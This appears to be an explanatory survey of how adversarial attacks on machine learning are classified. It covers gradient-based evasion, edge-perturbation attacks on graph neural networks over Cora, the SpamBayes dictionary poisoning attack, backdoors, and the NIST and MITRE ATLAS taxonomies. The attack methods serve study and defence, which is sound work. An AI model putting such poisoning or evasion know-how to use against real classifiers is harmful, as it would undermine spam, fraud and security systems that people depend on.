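# Classifying adversarial attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, with attacks on graphs and other discrete inputs

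## Models, graphs and what counts as an attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and defenses against them. An attacker might reword a spam message until a filter lets it through, or slip false records into the data a bank uses to train its fraud detector. Researchers usually describe an attack by what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about the system, when the attacker can act and what the attacker can change. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 references on the subject on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

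Much of the vocabulary for adversarial attacks comes from work on images. It fits inputs such as social networks, sentences and programs less well because of how the models work.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two, spam and legitimate mail. The model takes the input as a list of numbers called features, which for an email might be a 1 or a 0 for each word in a dictionary. It combines the features with adjustable numbers called parameters to produce a probability for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability.

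The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A filter that gives a spam message a 90% probability of being spam has a loss of about 0.11, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of about 2.30. In training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss over a set of examples that people have labelled. In deployment, the parameters normally stay fixed while the model classifies new, unlabelled inputs. An attacker with access to the training data therefore has different options from one who can only send inputs to the finished model.

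The training algorithm uses the gradient to determine how to adjust the parameters. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent moves every parameter a short way against its slope, then recalculates the gradient and repeats.

An attacker can run the same calculation on the input. With the parameters held fixed, the slopes now show which way to nudge each pixel of a picture to make the loss go up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that takes a single step:

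$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct class, $\theta$ the parameters, $J$ the loss and $\nabla_x$ the gradient with respect to the input. The attack moves every feature by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of the gradient for that feature.

Small changes to many features can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 features by a weight and adds up the results, and that the weights have an average magnitude of 0.1. Shifting every feature by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. With $\epsilon$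 at 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the error rose to 99%, though people can still read digits altered by that much. The attack also works on deep networks, but it is less certain that linearity fully explains why. Vassilev and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that models rely on features that do not match human perception.

### Inputs that cannot change by small amounts

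All of this assumes that a feature can change by as little as 0.01, which is true of a pixel but not of discrete inputs. No word is one per cent of the way from "refund" to "invoice". A program contains one instruction or another, and swapping one for another may stop it from running. Two accounts in a social network either have a link or they don't.

The model's formula will often still accept a fractional value, so an attacker can compute a gradient for a link that does not exist. But that gradient describes the effect of adding a tiny fraction of a link, and the attacker has to add a whole one. The loss might rise at first and then fall before the link is complete. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features, concluded that gradient-based approaches were not suited to such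 data. That conclusion was too broad, since a later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020), describes an attack that uses gradients to rank the possible links and then adds or removes whole ones. The gradient helps the attacker choose which links to try, but it does not guarantee that changing them will increase the loss.

A small $\epsilon$ also ensures that the altered image still shows what it showed before. Changing one word of a text may not preserve its meaning, since even replacing "not" with "now", a one-letter change, can reverse a sentence. Program files and network traffic must also follow their own rules, and Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network-security classifiers which found that methods borrowed from continuous data produce infeasible examples.

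### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. For $N$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $N \times N$ table whose entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node and one column per feature. The model's only inputs are $A$ and $X$, and an attacker may alter either.

The standard small example is Cora, a network of 2,708 machine-learning papers with citations as edges. Kipf and Welling (2016) tested their graph convolutional network (GCN) on it in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) still uses it. Each row of Cora's $X$ has 1,433 entries that mark which words from a fixed list appear in the paper. Each paper has one of seven topics, which *Graph Signal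 Processing* (2020) lists as case-based methods, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, rule learning and theory.

Published edge counts for Cora disagree. Kipf and Welling give 5,429 citation links. Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, give 5,278 undirected edges. Two papers that cite each other make two links but one edge, which may explain some of the difference. *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) lists 10,556, which counts each of the 5,278 edges once in each direction. The graph is sparse on any of these counts. There are about 3.67 million pairs of papers, and an average paper has 3.9 neighbours. An attacker who could add or remove an edge at any two of these pairs would have about 6.7 trillion combinations to choose from.

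Models perform three main tasks on graphs. Node classification predicts the class of each unlabelled node, such as the topic of a paper in Cora. Link prediction identifies pairs of nodes that should have an edge, such as citations missing from a database. Graph classification gives one label to an entire graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic, and its training data consist of many graphs. A graph classification model has to combine its node representations into one, a step called pooling. *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (2025) argues that robustness researchers have often overlooked this step. According to Jin and colleagues, most published attacks concern individual nodes.

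A graph neural network (GNN) computes a node's representation from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. In a simple version, one layer takes an average:

$$h_v = \sigma\left( W \cdot \frac{1}{|N(v)|+1} \sum_{u \,\in\, N(v)\cup\{v\}} x_u \right)$$

The set $N(v)$ contains the neighbours of node $v$, and $|N(v)|$ is their number. The vector $x_u$ holds the features of node $u$. The matrix $W$ holds weights that the model learns in training and applies in the same way at every node, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) presents this rule as a close relative of the GCN, which scales each neighbour's contribution slightly differently. *Meta-learning optimizes predictions of missing links in real-world networks* (2025) uses the same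 layer for link prediction.

A second layer lets each node receive information from its neighbours' neighbours. The final layer has one output per class, and the model is trained like any other classifier, with the loss summed over the labelled nodes. Kipf and Welling used two layers and gave the model labels for 20 papers per topic, or 140 of the 2,708 papers.

One false edge can change a paper's averaged features. If a paper has three neighbours and none of the four papers contains a given word, the averaged feature for that word is 0. Adding an edge to a paper that contains the word raises the average to 1/5, or 0.2. For a paper with 30 neighbours, the same edge raises it only to 1/32, about 0.03. In both cases the paper's own text and $W$ are unchanged. A model that classifies each picture separately has no counterpart to this indirect change. Zügner and colleagues give the example of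 a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and manipulates them so that the model misjudges another account that the fraudster does not control.

### Homophily, and when the test nodes arrive

Averaging over neighbours makes sense if neighbours tend to be alike. Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a class, usually measured as the fraction of edges that join nodes with the same label. Zhu and colleagues report a value of 0.81 for Cora. Graphs at 0.5 or above typically count as homophilous, by the convention in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021). In heterophilic graphs, linked nodes tend to differ in class. Dating networks are often heterophilic, as are some purchasing networks, where fraudsters link to accomplices more than to other fraudsters.

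Zhu and colleagues measured how much this matters by building artificial graphs with a chosen level of homophily. At 0.7, a GCN classified 84.5% of nodes correctly, against 71.7% for a plain neural network that ignored the edges. At 0.1, the GCN managed only 37.1% and the plain network 74.9%, so using the edges made the results worse. Low homophily does not always have this effect. On Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages with a homophily of 0.22, the GCN's accuracy was only 36.9%, but the plain network's was lower still at 29.7%. It seems safe to conclude that a GCN trained on a graph like Cora relies on neighbours being similar, and that an edge between papers on different topics gives it misleading evidence.

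Graph learning also has two settings, which differ in when the nodes to be classified appear. In the transductive setting, they are already in the graph during training, with their features and edges visible and only their labels missing. In the GCN experiment on Cora, for example, the model had 140 labels but all 2,708 rows of $X$. In the inductive setting, the nodes arrive after training, as new posts do on Reddit, or the model faces an entirely new graph, such as the protein interactions of another organism. The setting depends more on how a model is used than on its architecture. *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) points out that GCNs were introduced for transductive problems but can also work inductively. The setting determines whether an attacker who tampers with a test node also tampers with the training data.

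### Attacks, threat models and taxonomies

An attack is deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary errors, such as a classifier mislabeling a blurred photograph, out of their taxonomy. An attack that alters an input must also leave the true label unchanged. If rewording turns a spam message into a genuine invoice, the filter is right to let it through. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) defines an attack on a graph in the usual formal way, as a search among all graphs within a budget of allowed changes for the one that most increases the loss. The survey also cautions that a real adversary may not be able to change every edge. In the citation graph Cora, for example, an author can cite anything in a new paper but can't remove a reference from somebody else's.

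Five terms for attacks recur throughout the literature. Evasion changes the input to a trained model so that the model makes a wrong prediction. Poisoning changes the training data or the training process. A backdoor is a planted response that appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image. Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Model extraction recovers details of a model's architecture or parameters. The last two are meant to obtain information and need not cause any wrong predictions.

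These names do not describe the attacker, so researchers also write down a threat model, the stated assumptions about one attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Ngo and colleagues fix theirs before running any experiment. Their attacker has the training data and labels but no access to the parameters of the victim model (the model under attack), so it trains a substitute, or surrogate, and uses it to work out which changes to make. The attacker wants chosen nodes misclassified and may make up to a set number of changes to edges or features. A success rate means little without a threat model, because an attacker with more knowledge or permission to make more changes will generally do better against the same model.

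A taxonomy is a scheme of axes and values for sorting many attacks. The survey by Jin and colleagues sorts 14 entries in a table by the attacker's knowledge, whether the attack has chosen targets, whether it is evasion or poisoning, what it alters, the task and the kind of victim. Nettack, the method of Zügner and colleagues, is listed as an attack with partial knowledge and chosen targets that alters edges and features. Its row does not give the number of edges altered. The table classifies Nettack and two other entries as both evasion and poisoning.

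A threat model is poor if no real attacker resembles it, however carefully the experimenters state it. A taxonomy can describe every attack accurately and still be of little use if very different attacks fall into the same category or one attack belongs in several. Zügner and colleagues ran into this problem with taxonomies in 2018. They wrote that the established division between attacks on training data and attacks on test data was "not optimally suited" to their setting, where the model trains on the test nodes too.

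## How the main classification frameworks are built

The division between attacks on training data and attacks on test data, which Zügner and colleagues found unsuited to graphs, is older than graph neural networks. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a version of it in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), and most later frameworks have kept it in some form. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) gave a fuller account in *The security of machine learning*.

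### Three axes and eight classes

The Berkeley researchers had security software in mind, such as spam filters, virus scanners and programs that watch a network for intrusions. A classifier of this kind has two classes, harmful and benign, so it can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative lets something harmful through, and a false positive blocks something benign. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack along three axes, each with two values:

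- Influence: a causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished classifier.
- Security violation: an integrity attack gets harmful inputs through as false negatives, while an availability attack denies people the use of the system, usually through false positives.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one particular input, while an indiscriminate attack can succeed with any input from a broad class.

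Causative attacks correspond to poisoning. Most exploratory attacks correspond to evasion, although probing a classifier to learn about it also counts as exploratory. The three axes are independent and each has two values, so they give eight classes. Barreno and colleagues acknowledge that each axis is a spectrum, especially specificity.

They illustrate the classes with a spammer who wants to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" In a causative integrity attack, the spammer first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only checks which words occur can't distinguish the two. After training on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it is more likely to let the pitch through. The attack is targeted if the spammer has one message to deliver and indiscriminate if any of many variants would do. An exploratory integrity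 attack is simpler, since the spammer only replaces typical spam words with rarer synonyms.

Barreno and colleagues found few published exploratory availability attacks on learning components. They suspected that anyone who wants to deny service and can't touch the training data has easier ways to do it. Their example is a spammer who forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge campaign, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's inbox. This is hardly an attack on machine learning, because the replies aren't spam and the filter makes no mistake. They also suggested an attack that would exploit the model itself, in which the attacker sends many emails with pictures to a filter that runs slow image analysis.

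The specificity axis did little to separate papers in the existing literature. Every paper on causative attacks went into both the targeted and the indiscriminate row. Some of those papers contain separate attacks of each kind, so the axis may still distinguish individual attacks.

A more serious gap is that the influence axis covers whether the attacker can alter the training data, but not how much of it. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Kearns and Li that an attacker with full control over a fraction $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$ of the training examples can, in general, prevent a learner from reliably getting its error down to $\epsilon$. For a target error of 10%, that is about 9% of the examples.

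### The contest as a game

Barreno and colleagues also wrote the contest between attacker and defender as a game with a fixed order of moves. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) restated it in a paper that happens to share its title with the NIST report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm $H$.
2. The attacker, who may know $H$, chooses two procedures. $A^{(train)}$ tampers with the training data and $A^{(eval)}$ tampers with the data that the classifier will face later.
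3. The algorithm learns a classifier $f$ from the tampered training data.
4. The players compare the predictions of $f$ with the true labels on the tampered evaluation data.

The influence axis determines which moves are legal. In an exploratory attack $A^{(train)}$ does nothing, and in a causative attack the attacker may use both procedures. The other two axes determine what counts as winning. In the 2010 version, a function $C$ assigns a cost to the defender for each prediction, and the players add up

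$$\sum_{(x,y)} C(x, f(x), y)$$

over the evaluation data. For a targeted availability attack on one email, $C$ might be 1 if the filter marks that email as spam and 0 in every other case. For an indiscriminate attack it would be 1 for each legitimate email that the filter blocks. The defender moves first, so a good choice of $H$ has to hold up against an attacker who already knows what it is.

Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third kind of security violation, in which the attacker uses the classifier's responses to infer confidential information. This nominally raises the number of classes from eight to twelve. Privacy violations fit the game less neatly, because step 4 scores wrong predictions and a privacy attack need not cause any. Huang and colleagues call these violations qualitatively different and discuss them in a separate section.

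Their paper also describes the attacker in more detail than the three axes do. They divide the attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the learning algorithm, the features and the data. They also distinguish two models of tampering. In the insertion model, the attacker can add a limited number of examples and choose their content freely. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the existing examples, but only by a limited amount.

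A spammer fits the insertion model. Huang and colleagues illustrate the alteration model with an attack on a detector that uses one measurement for each of 54 links to look for unusual traffic volumes on a backbone network. The attacker can't create a new hour of network history, and other people's traffic is always present, but the attacker can add junk traffic. The aim was to make the detector miss a later flooding attack. An attacker who could see the traffic only at the point of entry raised the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28% by adding an average of 10% to the traffic on the links.

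### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

The best-known example from the Berkeley group is an attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. SpamBayes scores each token (roughly a word) by estimating the probability that an email containing it is spam. It combines the scores of all the tokens in a message, assuming they are independent, and compares the result with two thresholds to label the message spam, unsure or ham (legitimate mail).

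In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain an enormous list of ordinary words. The victim's filter trains on these emails as spam, which raises the spam score of every word on the list. Later legitimate emails contain many of the same words, so the filter starts to block them. A spammer gains if the victim turns the filter off and sees the advertisements. A dishonest business might use the same attack to stop a competitor from receiving orders.

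Rare words make this possible. If a word appears in 2 legitimate emails and no spam, training the filter on 100 attack emails containing that word raises the share of its appearances that are in spam from 0% to 98%. For a common word that appears in 3,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 spam messages, the share rises only from 25% to 27%. (SpamBayes also smooths its estimates, which this calculation ignores.) Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next email, but most emails contain several rare words, so an attacker who poisons all rare words at once will affect most of the victim's mail.

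Huang and colleagues started with a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and let attack emails make up as much as 10% of it. They compared attacks using a spelling dictionary, attacks using lists of 25,000 and 90,000 words from the Usenet discussion groups, and an idealised optimal attack. The attacks were highly effective even with a small percentage of attack emails. The original report of the experiment, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson and colleagues, 2008), concluded that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages, or 100 in a set of 10,000, could make the filter useless.

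An attacker who knows only the victim's language can send a whole dictionary, while one who also knows which words are common in email can send a shorter list that works at least as well. Huang and colleagues also tested a targeted version called the focused attack, in which the attacker tries to block one particular email and guesses which words it will contain. They simulated 200 of these attacks on an inbox of 5,000 messages, with a 50% chance of guessing each word.

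The researchers chose an availability attack because the victim labels the mail. To make the filter accept spam, an attacker would need the victim to mark spam as legitimate, which few people would do in their own inbox. It is easy to get the victim to mark a strange message full of random words as spam. The researchers noted that a web mail service is different, since some of its users may be spammers who mislabel messages on purpose. Which class of attack is feasible can therefore depend on facts about the victim that the three axes don't cover.

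### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a review of the field's first ten years, places the Berkeley axes within a larger framework. It describes an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and derives the attack strategy from those three. The goal includes the security violation and the specificity, with a separate entry for whether the attacker wants one chosen wrong class or any wrong class. Knowledge covers the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Capability includes the Berkeley influence axis and any limits on the changes the attacker can make.

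The strategy is a formula:

$$D_c^{*} \in \arg\max_{D_c' \,\in\, \Phi(D_c)} \mathcal{A}(D_c', \theta)$$

Here $D_c$ is the data the attacker starts with, $\Phi(D_c)$ is the set of all altered versions the attacker is able and allowed to produce, and $\theta$ is what the attacker knows. The objective $\mathcal{A}$ measures how well an altered version serves the attacker's goal, given that knowledge. The best attack $D_c^{*}$ is the version in $\Phi(D_c)$ with the highest value of $\mathcal{A}$.

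For the dictionary attack, $D_c$ could be a batch of 100 emails. $\Phi(D_c)$ then contains every possible wording of those emails, $\theta$ includes the public source code of SpamBayes and the victim's language, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the amount of legitimate mail that the filter blocks afterwards. The attacker has to train a copy of the filter on each wording to calculate $\mathcal{A}$ for it. In an exploratory attack, the attacker only has to run a trained model on the altered input, which takes much less computation.

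The same formula covers an attacker who wants a GCN to misclassify one paper in Cora and may add one edge anywhere in the graph. $\Phi$ contains 3.66 million graphs, one for each pair of papers that has no edge yet, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the loss on the chosen paper. With a surrogate model, the attacker could try every graph and keep the best. If the attacker may add five edges, there are more than $10^{30}$ graphs, which is too many to try.

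This framework can include details that the three axes leave out, such as the share of training data the attacker controls, because $\Phi$ and $\mathcal{A}$ can be anything. The formula makes researchers' assumptions easy to find and compare, but it does not by itself determine whether two attacks belong to the same class.

Biggio and Roli returned to sorting attacks in a table, with the three security violations on one side and training or test data on the other. They left two of its six cells empty, those for privacy attacks through training data and availability attacks through test data. The Berkeley group had struggled to find examples of the latter. In the same year, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018) organised attacks in *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* around the pipeline that carries data from the physical world through a model to a decision.

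### The NIST taxonomy

NIST began work on a common terminology with a 2019 draft, replaced it with a new draft in 2023 and published the finished guidelines in January 2024. Vassilev and colleagues wrote the current final version, the March 2025 edition, to unify the earlier frameworks in one standard vocabulary.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The system is either predictive AI, which includes classifiers, or generative AI, which has its own taxonomy. Attacks on predictive AI are classified by the remaining four attributes, with the stage of attack also covering the learning method, such as supervised or federated learning.

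The goals are the familiar three of availability, integrity and privacy. The old influence axis becomes a list of six capabilities:

- training data control, the power to insert or modify training examples
- model control, the power to change the model's parameters
- testing data control, the power to alter inputs to the deployed model
- label limit, which means that the attacker does not choose the labels of the poisoned examples
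- source code control, the power to change the learning algorithm's code or the libraries it uses
- query access, the power to send inputs to the model and see its predictions

Label limit is an odd entry because it describes something the attacker can't do. An attacker can combine the other five. A backdoor, for example, normally requires control of both training data and test data, because the attacker has to plant the trigger during training and then include it in inputs to the trained model. The Berkeley taxonomy classifies any attack that affects the training data as causative, so a backdoor has the same influence value as an attack that needs no access after training.

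The report then gives each class of attack a number, so that other documents can refer to it exactly. Evasion, for instance, is NISTAML.022. The index for predictive AI has four headings:

| Heading | Attack classes |
|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | Model poisoning (.011), clean-label poisoning (.012), data poisoning (.013), energy-latency (.014) |
| Integrity (.02) | Clean-label poisoning (.012), clean-label backdoor (.021), evasion (.022), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), black-box evasion (.025), model poisoning (.026) |
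| Privacy (.03) | Model extraction (.031), reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), property inference (.034) |
| Supply chain (.05) | Model poisoning (.051) |

"Clean-label" means that the label limit applies. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly rather than through the data. Reconstruction recovers the content of training records, and property inference recovers facts about the training data as a whole. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker uses inputs that make a model consume as much time or power as possible. The attacker needs only query access, so the attack belongs in the cell that Biggio and Roli left empty. It resembles the flood of picture emails that Barreno and colleagues imagined in 2010.

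The numbering is not entirely consistent. Clean-label poisoning has the same number under two headings, while model poisoning has a different number under each of its three headings. "Supply chain" is a route into a system, while the other headings are attackers' goals. Only evasion has a separate class based on the attacker's knowledge, with its own number for black-box evasion. Since June 2025, the web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report has carried a notice of an error on the report page that contains this index, so readers may want to check the correction before citing the numbers.

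Vassilev and colleagues state that the taxonomy is independent of data modality, the kind of data that a model processes. They list the most common modalities in the literature as images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables. The list leaves out graphs, though it doesn't have to be complete, and the names of the classes do apply to graphs, since researchers have published evasion, poisoning and backdoor attacks on them. It is less clear that the capabilities apply. The taxonomy separates training data control from testing data control, which makes sense when an attacker can alter one kind of data without altering the other. In the transductive setting, an attacker who adds an edge to a test node also alters the training data.

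In March 2025 NIST planned to update the report every year. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, which take actions as well as make predictions, and has a separate index for attacks on them. Its title keeps the phrase "adversarial machine learning", but the text refers to AI as "SI", for super intelligence. This is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

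### A catalogue of steps

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. ATLAS breaks an attack into steps and lists the ways to carry out each one, whereas the frameworks above classify the attack as a whole. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some point in the attack, such as getting access to a model, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

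The July 2026 release of the data by MITRE (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen, including Reconnaissance, Initial Access, Credential Access and Exfiltration, come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of break-ins to ordinary computer networks. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access ranges from using a product that contains the model to full knowledge of the model's internals, and AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a surrogate or poisoning the target model.

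The catalogue grew from 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to about 101 techniques and 57 case studies by May 2026, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security staff. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that releases are now monthly and that much of the new material concerns language models and agents.

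One ATLAS case study shows what the step-by-step format adds. In 2020 Microsoft's internal security testers attacked a model the company used to allocate cloud resources. They sent it enough queries to build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled wrongly, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. The NIST taxonomy would class this as two attacks with different goals, a model extraction followed by an evasion. ATLAS records it as a single sequence, so a defender can look for the earliest step that would have been visible.

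ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, which none of the academic frameworks do. "Feasible" means someone has made the technique work in a research setting. "Demonstrated" and "Realized" require stronger evidence, up to and including use in a real incident. But the grades apply to single steps, many of which are mundane. MITRE rates the general technique of acquiring public AI artifacts, such as software and model parameters, as Realized, and its narrower entry for acquiring datasets as Demonstrated. Neither rating is much evidence of whether anyone outside a laboratory has used such material to fool a classifier.

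### Two attacks in every framework

The table below classifies two attacks under each framework. The first is the dictionary attack, and the second adds one edge to Cora so that a GCN predicts the wrong topic for one chosen paper. The second attacker has the data and labels, as in the experiments by Ngo and colleagues, and trains a surrogate model. The ATLAS entries follow MITRE's definitions of the tactics.

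| Attack | Barreno and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Biggio and Roli | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary attack on SpamBayes | Causative, availability, indiscriminate | Same class; $A^{(train)}$ inserts emails and $A^{(eval)}$ does nothing | Maximise blocked legitimate mail over all wordings of a fixed number of emails | Clean-label poisoning for availability (.012) | Resource Development (word list), AI Attack Staging (poisoning), Impact (filter unusable) |
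| One added edge in Cora | Targeted; causative if the model trains on the altered graph, otherwise exploratory; integrity only by analogy | Same class; in the transductive setting one change serves as both $A^{(train)}$ and $A^{(eval)}$ | Maximise the loss on the chosen paper over 3.66 million graphs | Targeted poisoning (.024) or evasion (.022) | Resource Development (public data), AI Attack Staging (surrogate, choice of edge), Impact (wrong topic) |

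The dictionary attack has a clear place in all of the frameworks, though only its NIST category takes some thought. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the labels in ordinary data poisoning. In the dictionary attack, the victim labels the strange emails as spam without the attacker's input, so it is clean-label poisoning by NIST's definition.

The added edge is harder to classify. Barreno and colleagues defined integrity and availability through false negatives and false positives, and deliberately restricted their analysis to two classes. Cora has seven topics and none of them is harmful, so a neural networks paper that the model labels as theory is neither a false negative nor a false positive. NIST's broader definition of integrity solves this problem because it covers any prediction that the attacker has forced to suit their own purpose. The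 attack must still be classified as poisoning or evasion, which depends on when the victim trains the model and not on anything the attacker does differently.

The frameworks also differ in whether they account for who could add the edge. Someone with write access to the citation database could link any two papers. An ordinary author can only write a new paper and cite others in it, which adds a node as well as edges, so that author cannot produce any of the 3.66 million graphs. These two attackers have different sets $\Phi$ in Biggio and Roli's formula, and Huang and colleagues' distinction between alteration and insertion also separates them. In the Berkeley and NIST frameworks, both can fall into the same class, as targeted attackers with influence over the training data.

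## What the attacker wants

The database editor and the ordinary author who might add an edge to Cora can make different changes, but both want the classifier to assign a wrong topic to one chosen paper. Biggio and Roli divide such a goal into the security violation, the choice of victims (attack specificity) and the type of error (error specificity).

### Any wrong class, or one in particular

An error-generic attacker is satisfied with any wrong class, while an error-specific attacker needs one chosen wrong class. Let $f_l(x)$ be the score that a trained model gives to class $l$ on input $x$, and let $k$ be the true class. The error-generic attacker looks for an altered input $x'$ that solves

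$$\max_{x'} \Big[ \max_{l \neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x') \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max}$$

The bracket is the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the true class, so the model makes a mistake as soon as it is above zero. The distance $d$ measures how far the altered input is from the original, and $d_{\max}$ is the budget. An attacker who wants class $t$ solves

$$\max_{x'} \Big[ f_t(x') - \max_{l \neq t} f_l(x') \Big]$$

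under the same limit. Suppose a model gives a neural networks paper a score of 2.0 for its true topic, 1.5 for theory, 0.2 for rule learning and less for everything else. The error-generic attacker starts at −0.5 and has to make up half a point. An attacker who wants the paper labelled as rule learning starts at −1.8. Any altered input that satisfies the error-specific attacker also satisfies the error-generic one, so the error-generic attacker never needs a larger budget.

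With only two classes, the formulas for error-specific and error-generic attacks are identical, which is probably why the Berkeley taxonomy didn't separate them. The distinction matters more as the number of classes grows. Biggio and Roli give results for the vision system of the humanoid robot iCub, which sorts objects into 28 classes. In one error-specific attack, small changes to a picture of a laundry detergent made the classifier label it as a cup, whereas an error-generic attack would have succeeded with any of the 27 wrong labels.

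### One node or the whole graph

For a graph, let $f_{v,c}(A, X)$ be the score that a GNN gives to class $c$ at node $v$. An error-generic attack on one chosen node with true class $y_v$ is

$$\max_{(A', X') \in \Phi(A, X)} \Big[ \max_{c \neq y_v} f_{v,c}(A', X') - f_{v,y_v}(A', X') \Big]$$

where $\Phi(A, X)$ is the set of altered graphs within the budget $\Delta$. The error-specific version changes the bracket in the same way as before. An attacker who wants mistakes at every node in a set $T$ usually adds up the losses:

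$$\max_{(A', X') \in \Phi(A, X)} \; \sum_{u \in T} \ell\big(f_u(A', X'), y_u\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss and $f_u$ is the list of scores at node $u$. In a poisoning attack, $f$ is the model trained on the altered graph.

The attacker can't treat the sum as a set of separate single-node attacks, because all the nodes in $T$ share one adjacency matrix and one budget. Changing an edge to cause a mistake at one paper may correct a mistake at another, and it leaves fewer changes for the remaining papers. By contrast, Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel 1,000 images can work on them one at a time.

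The total loss is also a poor measure of the number of mistakes. If the probability of the correct class at some node falls from 10% to 1%, the loss there rises by 2.30, but the model was already wrong about that node. In a two-class problem, a fall from 55% to 45% adds a mistake but raises the loss by only 0.20. An attacker who maximises the total loss may therefore use much of the budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies.

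### Three meanings of "targeted"

Huang and colleagues kept the Berkeley use of "targeted" for attacks on one or a few chosen inputs. Much of the later work on images uses it for attacks that seek a chosen wrong class. To avoid this clash, Biggio and Roli use the terms "error-specific" and "error-generic". They explain in a footnote that an earlier paper had called specific and generic errors "targeted" and "indiscriminate", but that they did not follow it because those words already referred to the choice of victims.

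Despite their footnote, the word "targeted" still causes confusion. In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call white-box evasion targeted if the attacker selects the class, and untargeted if any incorrect class will do. For poisoning, they use "targeted" to mean that the attack changes predictions on a small number of chosen samples. Their general description of evasion adds to the confusion by defining adversarial examples as samples whose classification can be changed to a class of the attacker's choice. This definition excludes error-generic attacks, several of which they describe later.

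Papers on graphs generally follow the older meaning, with chosen nodes on one side and the whole graph on the other. When Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, review earlier attacks, they contrast Nettack's single target node with "untargeted" attacks on a model's general performance. The survey by Jin and colleagues divides attacks in the same way. Here is how the different conventions describe four attacks on Cora:

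| Attack | Biggio and Roli | Graph papers | Many image papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen paper gets any wrong topic | Targeted, error-generic | Targeted | Untargeted |
| One chosen paper gets the topic "theory" | Targeted, error-specific | Targeted | Targeted |
| As many papers as possible get any wrong topic | Indiscriminate, error-generic | Untargeted | Untargeted |
| As many papers as possible get the topic "theory" | Indiscriminate, error-specific | Untargeted | Targeted |

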